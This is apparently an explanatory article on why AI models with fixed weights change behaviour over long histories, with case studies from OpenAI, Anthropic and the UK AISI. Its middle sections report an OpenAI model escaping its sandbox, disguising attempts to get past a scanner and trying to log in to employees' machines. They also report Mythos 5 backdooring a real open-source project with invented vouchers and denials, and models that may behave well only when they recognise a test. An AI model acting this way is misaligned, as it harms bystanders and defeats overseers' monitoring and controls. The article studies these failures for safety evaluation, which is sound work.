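# Testing an AI model's dispositions over long histories instead of fresh sessions

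## How can a model whose weights never change behave differently as its history grows?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The result depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and answers in the way its developer wants. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual order with an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains the assistant, freezes its weights, evaluates it for safety and capability, and releases it. Users then work with the same frozen model for months.

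A model's output depends on both its weights and its input, and the input grows during use even when the weights are fixed. At the fortieth turn of a conversation, a chat assistant receives the thirty-nine turns before it. An agent, which is a model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools such as a browser or a file editor, also receives the results of its earlier tool calls. The model's disposition, meaning the probability of each behaviour given each input, can therefore stay the same while its behaviour changes as the history grows, just as a fixed tax schedule produces a different bill when income rises.

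A typical safety test runs in a fresh session that contains only some instructions and a test question, so it includes none of this accumulated history.

### What the model receives at each step

The network retains nothing between calls, so everything it needs to take into account must be in the context window, the span of tokens it can process at once. These windows have become large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. The history is everything in the window before the next step, including instructions, earlier turns, tool results, summaries, and notes fetched from storage.

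Long tasks fill even a large context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, gives the example of a research agent that reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, some 330,000 tokens in total, before it starts writing its synthesis. The tutorial describes several remedies. The lightest is to delete old tool results and keep only a record of each call, since the agent can fetch the material again. Compaction goes further and replaces the whole transcript with a summary.

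According to Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, when the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default and never less than 50,000), the model writes a summary of the conversation so far, the software drops everything before the summary, and the run continues from there. The default prompt asks for anything that would help finish the task, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. It does not mention restrictions the user set at the start, though a developer can substitute a prompt that does. Compaction is lossy by design, and an aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

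Memory keeps information outside the context window. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model creates, reads, updates and deletes files in a directory that outlasts the session. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* distinguishes memory from compaction by purpose. Compaction lets the current run continue, while memory lets later runs reuse what earlier ones learned. To retrieve stored material, a program searches a store of documents or past conversations and pastes the best matches into the context. Users of ChatGPT's memory in 2025 noticed that the model either knew something from another session or did not, with nothing in between, as one would expect if its knowledge depended on whether the relevant snippet was in the window.

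The state of a deployed system therefore includes the stored memory and the files and systems the model can act on, as well as the text in the context window. All of these change during a run, while the model's weights stay fixed.

### A fixed function with a growing input

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact description of how a model with fixed weights generates text. For a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K positions, the model is a function f that maps every sequence of up to K tokens to a probability distribution over the T possible next tokens. Freezing the weights fixes f. Each step computes f(h) for the current history h, draws a token x from that distribution, and appends it to form the new history h + x. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out. (Compaction is a more elaborate way of handling a full window.)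 The next history depends only on the current one and the token drawn, so the process is a Markov chain with histories as its states.

A deployed model also receives text from outside. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) represents this by letting each new token come either from the model's own distribution or from an external input, such as a user or a tool. Either way, the token joins the state and conditions everything the model generates after it. For agents, it is more convenient to count each message or tool call as one step. A careless sentence the model writes at step 10 is then part of its input at step 11. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called its trajectory.

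Bhargava and colleagues take their framework from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that treats language models in this way. In Bhargava and colleagues' framework, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can steer the model to produce from a given starting text. Safety evaluation needs a slightly different set, made of states rather than outputs. A state is reachable in this sense if real use of the deployed system could produce it with non-negligible probability. A string of gibberish that an optimiser could find does not count merely because somebody could type it.

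With 100,000 possible tokens and a million positions, there are 100,000 to the power 1,000,000, or 10 to the power 5,000,000, full-length sequences. Zekri and colleagues make a similar count for GPT-3, a 2020 model with a much smaller window, and get about 10 to the power 9,632 possible transitions, compared with about 500 billion tokens of training text. Nearly all such sequences are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones by replacing T, the number of possible tokens, with b, the number that grammar and sense allow at a typical position, at every position after the first. If b were only 10, the million-token window would still allow about 10 to the power 1,000,004 sequences. Real use narrows this much further because people bring recurring tasks, but there are still too many sequences to list.

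Even with a huge input space, a few samples would be enough for testing if f hardly varied from one history to another. But the limited evidence suggests that a small change in the history can change f's output a lot. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts to place in front of them. With at most ten tokens, they could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely. This shows that a short addition to the history can have a large effect, but not that ordinary conversation produces such effects, because the models were small ones from 2023 and the prompts came from an optimiser.

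### Drift as the distance between two answers

Detecting drift in a model requires holding something constant, and the natural choice is the question. In a matched probe, the tester asks the model the same question q with an empty history (only the standing instructions) and after the history h, then compares the two distributions of answers.

Drift(q, h) = distance between P(answer | q) and P(answer | h, q)

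Total variation is a convenient distance: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of answers. Suppose a model agrees to falsify a figure in 2% of fresh sessions and in 11% of sessions that follow three hours of work on a failing project. The drift on that probe is then at least 0.09. Evaluators see only samples, so they have to repeat the probe many times to estimate these probabilities. Distinguishing 2% from 11% by the usual statistical standards takes somewhat more than a hundred repetitions in each condition, and rarer behaviours need far more.

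Geng et al. (2025) used a before-and-after version of this design in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They measured a model's beliefs, had it talk or read at length, then measured its beliefs again. According to AIhub's account of the study, *The malleable mind* (2026), the second measurement covered both the beliefs the model stated when asked and those implied by its decisions or tool calls. Stated beliefs and behavior can change separately, so a test that only asks for opinions can miss a change in behavior.

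Adding any text to a model's history may degrade performance a little, whatever the text says. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task with no memory, with a neutral memory and with a biased one, and counts as drift only how much more performance degrades with the biased memory than with the neutral one. Comparing with an empty history is the right way to check whether a fresh-session test predicts behaviour in use, but finding out what caused a change requires comparing with a neutral history.

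A large distance also doesn't always mean trouble, because an agent can take a different next step and still reach the same outcome. *DriftGuard* (2026) runs paired trajectories to isolate the effect of a memory, and scores the change in the next action (which tool, which arguments, what order of execution) separately from the change in the final outcome for security and the task.

The word "drift" is also used for divergence between two models, which can mislead. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the predictions of several open models differed from GPT-4.1's at each turn of the same conversation. In an eight-turn rewriting task and in simulated customer-service dialogues, the divergence settled around a steady level instead of growing. Reminders of the goal lowered it; for one Llama model, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. This is good evidence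 against runaway divergence in conversations of that length. But the measure compares each model with GPT-4.1, not with its own fresh-session answers, so it would stay flat if a long conversation pushed both models the same way.

### Why long runs fail more often

An agent that goes wrong once in a hundred short tasks may go wrong in most of its long ones. That difference alone is not evidence of drift, because it may only be that long tasks give the agent more chances to fail. If each step fails with a constant probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand. The model hasn't changed during the run, and a fresh-session test with enough repetitions would have measured p correctly.

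Another reason is that some situations arise only late, so short tests don't include them. Under Anthropic's settings, compaction cannot happen before 50,000 tokens, so a test of a few thousand tokens cannot show what a model does with a summary of its own earlier work. Similarly, a model has to work for a while before it can discover that yesterday's results were wrong or find a password in the two-hundredth file. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the more worrying possibility that a model might form ambitious goals of its own only when given a particularly ambitious real task.

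The remaining reason is drift proper, in which the history changes the model's propensity, or the probability that the same situation produces the failure. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes one mechanism, in which an agent's outputs return as its inputs, so one needlessly wordy reply makes the next more likely to be wordy, and small biases compound. The same mechanism could plausibly reinforce worse habits than wordiness, but experiments are needed to determine how strong it is.

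The chance of failure at step t is the sum, over situations, of the probability of being in that situation at step t times the probability of failing in it given the history so far. A longer run has more steps at which the model can fail. Situations that arise late in a run change the first probability, and a change in the model's propensity to fail changes the second. If the failure rate per step stays level across comparable runs, repetition is enough to explain the failures. If the rate rises, evaluators can recreate the late situation in a short run. The situation caused the rise if the model fails there just as often, and the history caused it if the model fails less often.

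A situation can't always be separated from the history that led to it. For example, discovering that its own earlier work is wrong requires a model to have a history, so a short version of the test has to fake the earlier work. Pooling easy and hard tasks can also mislead evaluators. Runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the failure rate per step can fall over time even while the model gets worse over the course of every run.

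### The argument from frozen weights

There is a serious case that none of this matters much for a model's values. Training instils those values through an enormous number of small weight updates driven by a training signal, and using the model doesn't update its weights. Text in the context window can inform a model, mislead it or give it a role to play, but that text is gone when the session ends, and the next session starts from exactly the same function. Any answer that a model gives after a long history is also one it would have given to that same history on the day of its release, so the whole disposition was already there for evaluators to test. Memory files do persist, but they are mostly text that people can read and delete, and only an unusual note would make a well-trained model start scheming. A commenter on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025)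 called learning from context "way too weak to matter". The commenter was discussing learning new tasks, but if text cannot even teach a skill, it is hard to see how it would instil a goal.

Much of this is correct. The function before a long session and the function after it are identical. The weak step is the one from "the weights do not change" to "the behaviour cannot change much", and a mathematical result shows why. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a mechanism called attention gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the vector for the current token. A small network with weight matrix W then processes that vector. Write z for the (normalised) vector without any context and z_C for the vector with it. Now change the weights by

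ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

and multiply out: (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C. The altered weights without the context give the same result as the original weights with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a version of this for a simple transformer block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to complete models of the kinds now in use, with a further adjustment to a scaling vector. They checked it on two small Gemma 3 models, where the patched network, given no prompt, reproduced almost exactly the probabilities of the original network with its prompt.

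At any given moment, a frozen network with a history behaves just as some other network would in a fresh session, so fixed weights don't by themselves prevent behavior from changing. The patch is different for every token, though, and vanishes with the context. The theorem applies to a recipe in the context as much as to a corrupting conversation, so it doesn't measure how far any actual history moves a model's values.

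People deploy a model together with its state, and that state can hold lasting changes from what the model learns. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave frozen-weights agents an external memory of verdicts and corrections from earlier tasks. With Mistral Large, success on a single attempt rose to 2.6 times that of a baseline with a fixed document store, and across the study the agents solved 22 of 84 tasks that they had previously failed. This is a gain in skill, not a change in values, but it shows that a model can learn something lasting through context. Performance can also decline. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports agents that degrade as their memory drifts across sessions, and concludes that reliability is a property of the whole system around the model.

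Herd's essay describes how learning could change the way an agent applies its values. An agent might conclude, and note in its memory, that the word "people" covers some animals or some AI systems. It would then apply its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people to them too, even though its weights hadn't changed. When Herd wrote the essay in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory this way. Anthropic now documents a memory tool that lets the model decide what to write.

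The point about resets holds only in part. A reset trivially restores the network, but it restores the deployed system only if the operator also clears the memory, the files and whatever else the model has written, and operators keep those things because they are useful. Redwood Research similarly complains that AI companies, in their published risk reports, tend to assume that a model's motivations at the start of deployment remain representative throughout, even though text from one instance can reach others through shared code and memory. Evaluators had the whole disposition in front of them only in the sense that anyone who knows the rules of chess has every game in front of them. The frozen-weights argument establishes that there is a fixed disposition to study, but how much that disposition varies over the histories that real use produces is an empirical question that the argument does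 not answer.

### What freezing still offers evaluators

Frozen weights still help evaluators, because they make it possible to replay a history. Bhargava and colleagues point out that if the model always takes its most probable token, the system becomes deterministic, so the same history leads to the same continuation. On real hardware, though, small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. With random sampling, a replay reproduces the distribution of continuations but not the particular words. The evaluator also has to restore the files and tools to their earlier state, which may be impossible for an agent with access to the live internet.

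Fixed weights also let an evaluator branch a run. The evaluator can save a run at step 400 and continue it a hundred times, then return to step 400, delete one memory entry, and continue it another hundred times. The difference between the two batches is the effect of that entry. The paired trajectories in *DriftGuard* depend on this kind of branching, which is impossible with a human employee because the first interview changes the second.

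Finally, fixed weights let evidence about different histories accumulate over months and across laboratories. Results from March and October describe the same function as long as the provider serves the same weights. If a model updated its weights as it served users, the case that worries the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, each result would describe a network that had already changed by the time anyone read it.

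## What has gone wrong in long use that short tests did not show?

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, have published accounts of long use in which models did things that earlier tests had not shown. The accounts cover ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, an OpenAI research model that works alone for very long stretches, and a hacking exercise. A long run can fail more often because it has more steps, because some situations arise only late, or because the history changes how the model tends to behave. The cause is easier to identify in some of these accounts than in others.

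### Long conversations with people in distress

In August 2025, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported on a lawsuit by a California couple who say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son. That week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

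OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one that replaced it on October 3. On deliberately hard self-harm cases, the August version avoided disallowed content about 87% of the time when the user expressed an intent to self-harm, and about 81% of the time when the user wanted instructions. OpenAI had already tested for self-harm, but its tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania did not exist when the August version launched. When OpenAI ran them afterwards, the August version scored 51% on emotional reliance and 27% on psychosis or mania, while the October version scored 98% and 93%. The addendum doesn't break any of these scores down by conversation length, so although the low scores show that the earlier tests missed these topics, we can't tell from them whether length had an effect.

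To test long conversations, OpenAI built a new set from real-world scenarios, picking ones in which the model was likely to fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. It adds that when users ask for self-harm instructions, the October version's safety holds up better as the conversation goes on. The same version scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 hard self-harm conversations. These figures don't show that long conversations are safer, because the two sets contain different cases.

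OpenAI does not say whether the 95% is a share of conversations or of replies. One in twenty conversations goes wrong under the first reading, but under the second, if failures are independent, a twenty-reply conversation has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

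OpenAI describes a changed propensity, in which the user expresses the same intent but gets a worse answer later in the conversation. The remark that the October version's safety "holds up better" also suggests this, since it implies that the earlier version's safety declined more with length. But a person who stays in a conversation for hours also asks more often and in more ways, and the last request may be very different from the first. Separating these effects from a changed propensity would require sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 200, and OpenAI's posts report no such comparison.

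Sometimes a model should answer differently because of the conversation's history. OpenAI's May 2026 follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, deals with requests that look ordinary alone but alarming after earlier signs of distress. A model fails if it answers such a request exactly as it would in a fresh session, even though it shows no drift. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gives no starting rates.

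Warning signs can also be spread over separate chats. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for these cases. They are short notes about earlier danger signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The situation late in the history matters most here, because the test question shows no danger without the earlier chats.

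### OpenAI's long-running research model

An internal OpenAI model designed to work on its own for very long periods disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company began limited, monitored internal use of the model, it behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

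In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit to a public code repository. To do this, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model looked for other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automatic scanner blocked it, it disguised the attempt and openly told the user that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

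Having more chances to succeed may explain much of this. Suppose that any single attempt to get out of a sandbox has a one in fifty chance of working. A model that gives up after three attempts gets out about 6% of the time, and one that makes a hundred attempts gets out about 87% of the time. Neither model changes during its run. They differed from the start in how long they would keep trying, but either would seldom get out in a test that ends after a few attempts.

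Another of OpenAI's findings does suggest a changed propensity. Its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts (single runs of a model on a task), and training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. If a model obeys an instruction at step 5 and ignores it at step 5,000, something in between has changed its response. But the instruction may instead have dropped out of the context, for example through compaction, and OpenAI doesn't say which happened or how often. It also doesn't say whether forgetting contributed to the benchmark case, where the model had two conflicting instructions and may have remembered both.

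OpenAI then turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial evaluations, reasoning that an evaluation is most useful when its runs resemble real deployment in both length and kind. The company reports that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is the property one most wants in a safety test, and evidence of it is rare, so it is unfortunate that the post gives no figures.

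Before restoring access, OpenAI also replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards that included a monitor of the whole trajectory. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines. As OpenAI notes, a replay may not reproduce the original misconduct, so the replays are better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's disposition. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

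### The AISI cyber test

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The developers' misuse filters were off, and the agents had open internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

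Release testing had shown little sign of this. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of its Opus 4.8 model. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

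In the worst run, the agent tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then wrongly decided that an unrelated open-source project supplied software to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and invented people to vouch for it. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and kept going. The maintainer refused the submission. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic had introduced for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, before wider internal use as an agent, but a 34-hour run would not fit inside such a review.

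AISI puts the agent's persistence first among the causes, and persistence again gives the agent more chances to break the rules. The situation the agent faced late in a run also mattered. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the task, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with these faulty instructions, the model tried to attack the forbidden route, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. An agent has to try the permitted routes to learn that they don't work, so a short test would have to start with those failed attempts already in the history.

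The 122 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Part of the system's state was therefore stored on the public internet, and starting a new session did not clear it. This dependence between runs is a reason not to treat 10 in 122 as a failure rate. AISI also cautions that the 19 actions cluster into a few connected behaviours.

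### What the replays found

An agent that works for 34 hours is likely to depend on summaries of its earlier work. According to a secondhand account on thenote.app, this summarizing, called compaction, could remove safety-related reasoning from the agent's history. The source is weak, but one would expect this effect from a summary written to help finish a task. The same account describes Mythos 5 declining one harmful upload because of the real-world harm it would do, but continuing its attack on two developers.

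AISI also used compaction summaries in experiments. AISI (2026) returned to the incident in October, reasoning that models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the researchers compacted the transcript of the worst run into a summary and edited it. They then either let a model resume the task from the edited summary or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

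The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that some of the edits made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. When the researchers asked, the model agreed that an attack would be harmful, but when they let it continue, it attacked. It often justified this by concluding that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The model would have passed a safety test that consisted only of the researchers' question, even with the whole summary in its context.

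Anthropic ran its own replays and got a different result. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes, at a point before the attack, to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that after several steps along a path, the model is convinced by its own progress notes that the path is sound.

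The drop from 83% to 13% is the best evidence in these episodes that history changes propensity. It came from an edit to the notes, with the same weights and task, so extra chances to fail can't explain it.

Momentum is harder to establish. The early warning and the late evidence differed in content as well as timing, and continuing a half-finished attack is different from starting one. The 83% figure also comes from a single history, which the researchers chose because it had gone badly wrong. Overall, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs. The other three models were also continuing from Mythos 5's work, which they might never have done themselves.

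Timing may explain why AISI's edits made no difference when Anthropic's warning made a large one. Evidence that arrived late had little effect in Anthropic's replays too, and AISI's summaries may have placed the model further into its plan. The content of the warning is a less likely explanation because, Kumari reports, AISI also told the model that its actions could cause harm.

### Tests built from the incident

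AISI also turned the incident into simulated tests for other models. One measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI found that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra still carried out occasional attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. AISI might not have thought to look for this without the July incident, and it says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains an open technical question.

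The release assessment seems to have missed the problem in Mythos 5 at least partly because of what it covered, and test length may not be the main reason. The general assessment had rated Mythos 5 level with Opus 4.8. After earlier incidents with its models, Anthropic ran evaluations aimed at the specific faults it had seen, such as biased reasoning and recklessness, and Mythos 5 did unusually badly on these.

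In October AISI went further and tested eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5, both in these scenarios and in Anthropic's replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested, in which case the low rates might not carry over to real use.

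## Does behaviour change with the length of a history or with what it contains?

Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attack suggested that the content of a history affects behaviour, while OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's weakening safeguards suggested that length does. It is hard to tell from real histories which matters more, because longer conversations also contain more topics, more requests and more of the model's own replies. Several groups have therefore constructed their own histories and tried to change one feature at a time.

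Behaviour changes with both, but content has proved the more dependable influence. A few hundred words of the wrong kind can bring out behaviour that a model otherwise almost never shows. Length alone also has effects, sometimes large ones, but they run in opposite directions in different models, and some apparent changes in safety are part of a general breakdown in competence.

### Length with almost nothing in it

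The simplest way to test the effect of length is to add padding. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, with simulated tools, and that includes harmless versions of the same tasks. The study added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material, which in the main experiment were random tokens placed after the task description. To keep task difficulty from affecting the results, it used the easiest form of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

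With more padding, two models refused more harmful tasks and one refused fewer. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, according to the paper's abstract, although the results section describes the final rate as half the starting one. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the padding approached the limit of its context window, then rose sharply.

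The Grok 4 Fast result is weak evidence of a loss of safety, because at 200,000 tokens the model's score on the harmless tasks had dropped to zero, so it could not have committed fraud either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less often than with 200,000 but performed even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and they doubt that refusal rates in long contexts are informative unless the evaluator can tell what caused the refusals.

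The late refusals are more worrying. With longer padding, a larger share of refusals came after the agent had made a few tool calls rather than as soon as it read the task, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Outside a simulation, an agent that refuses at the third step may already have gathered the information or sent the first message.

The content and position of the padding both made a difference. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or encyclopedia articles than when it was random tokens, and fewest when it was other task descriptions. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding placed before the task did less damage than padding placed after it. So the distance between an instruction and the point where the model acts on it matters, as well as the total amount of text. Long agent runs usually have the less favourable arrangement, because the user's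 instructions come first and everything else is added after them.

These were 2025 models, and the two that broke down most clearly were cheap, fast ones. The exact rates are now of historical interest. The differences between models of the same year still matter, because they mean that a correction for length measured on one model can't be applied to another.

### Long conversations about ordinary things

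In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used realistic dialogue instead of random tokens. They had seven models play fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. That is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The user messages were scripted, but the models generated their own replies. The same models also went through the conversations without playing a character.

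The researchers then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full one, and asked the same test questions after each cut. This saves a lot of computation because one long conversation can be reused for every question in a test set. The method is also close to the ideal matched probe.

The models became safer over the course of the conversation. At the start, a model in character answered some unsafe questions that the same model without a character refused. When a test question asked how to kill someone as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, began to describe pressure points. After 102 rounds it refused, because it had slipped out of character and returned to its default behaviour. The researchers confirmed this by looking for word patterns that distinguish in-character answers from default ones, and found 41% fewer of them by the final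 round.

Default behaviour also changed somewhat. Half the conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and the other half were ordinary requests, such as for recipes or travel plans. In the conversations with ordinary requests, the quality of the models' answers to general instructions rose at first and then declined in the later rounds, with or without a character. The longest conversations were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window, so the whole history was still available to the models.

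The subject of the conversation affected the models' behaviour independently of its length. The models lost their characters faster in conversations about tasks than in interviews, even when Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. Only the interviews made the models more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as how to stage a massacre for a television show.

A model's internal activity also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far this activity lay along a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters it can play. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations with Qwen 3 32B in each of four fields. The model stayed within the assistant range during coding and writing help. It moved a long way towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the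 nature of AI, without any attempt to jailbreak it. The study measured activity, not harm. Still, people in distress have the kind of conversations that produced the most movement, and an evaluator who built long histories only from coding sessions would have seen almost none.

The persona result is also a reason for concern, because the models followed an instruction at the beginning of the context less closely over a hundred rounds. That instruction told them to behave like a vampire, so the change was an improvement, but an instruction to be careful might fade in the same way. This is one possible explanation for the forgotten instructions in OpenAI's long runs. Larger models kept following the persona instruction more closely, but even the largest of the seven followed it less over time.

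### What the model has discussed and read

Geng and colleagues tested models before and after they conversed or read. In the conversations, two models argued over moral dilemmas and over requests that may or may not be safe to answer. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated answer in 54.7% of cases. It did so in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed about a quarter of its answers in each setting.

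These percentages don't apply to a model's opinions in general, because the researchers chose questions on which models from different companies tend to disagree. A changed answer also isn't necessarily worse. Claude often persuaded its opponent that the doubtful requests were harmful by declining them.

In the reading experiments, no one argues with the model. It reads up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing and then answers survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%, mostly towards the politics of the text. The changes were smaller when the models did their own web research on similar subjects (1.7% for GPT-5), perhaps because research agents copy short excerpts and write summaries instead of reading whole books.

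With conservative texts, the models changed more as they read more, up to the longest length tested, 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, any change came early and further reading added little. The models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

One experiment by Geng and colleagues separates the effects of content and length better than they seem to have noticed. They found the sentences in each text that were most relevant to a survey topic, and either blanked them out or presented them alone. After the full conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on the chosen topics. With the relevant sentences blanked out, it still changed between 83% and 90%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a text changes the answers, rather than the specific information in it. But the fifty most relevant sentences on their own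 also changed 90% of the answers, so a few pages had as much effect as a book. The ten most relevant changed 77%. Each of these figures seems to rest on about thirty answers, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 the changes were too small to support any conclusion.

The researchers also tested whether models act on their new opinions, using tasks in which choosing a tool amounts to taking a position, such as buying plastic cutlery or an alternative. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its statements and 43.3% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27.2% of its statements and 37.8% of its actions. Statements shifted within the first few rounds, and actions kept shifting as the conversation continued. The style of persuasion affected the models' statements but had no significant effect on their actions. Statements and actions were totalled separately, so these results don't establish that the changed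 actions were the ones that matched the changed opinions.

Some of the change in actions may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its actions after reading and 9.9% after doing research, even though the research had barely changed its stated opinions. Using a neutral history as the baseline would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

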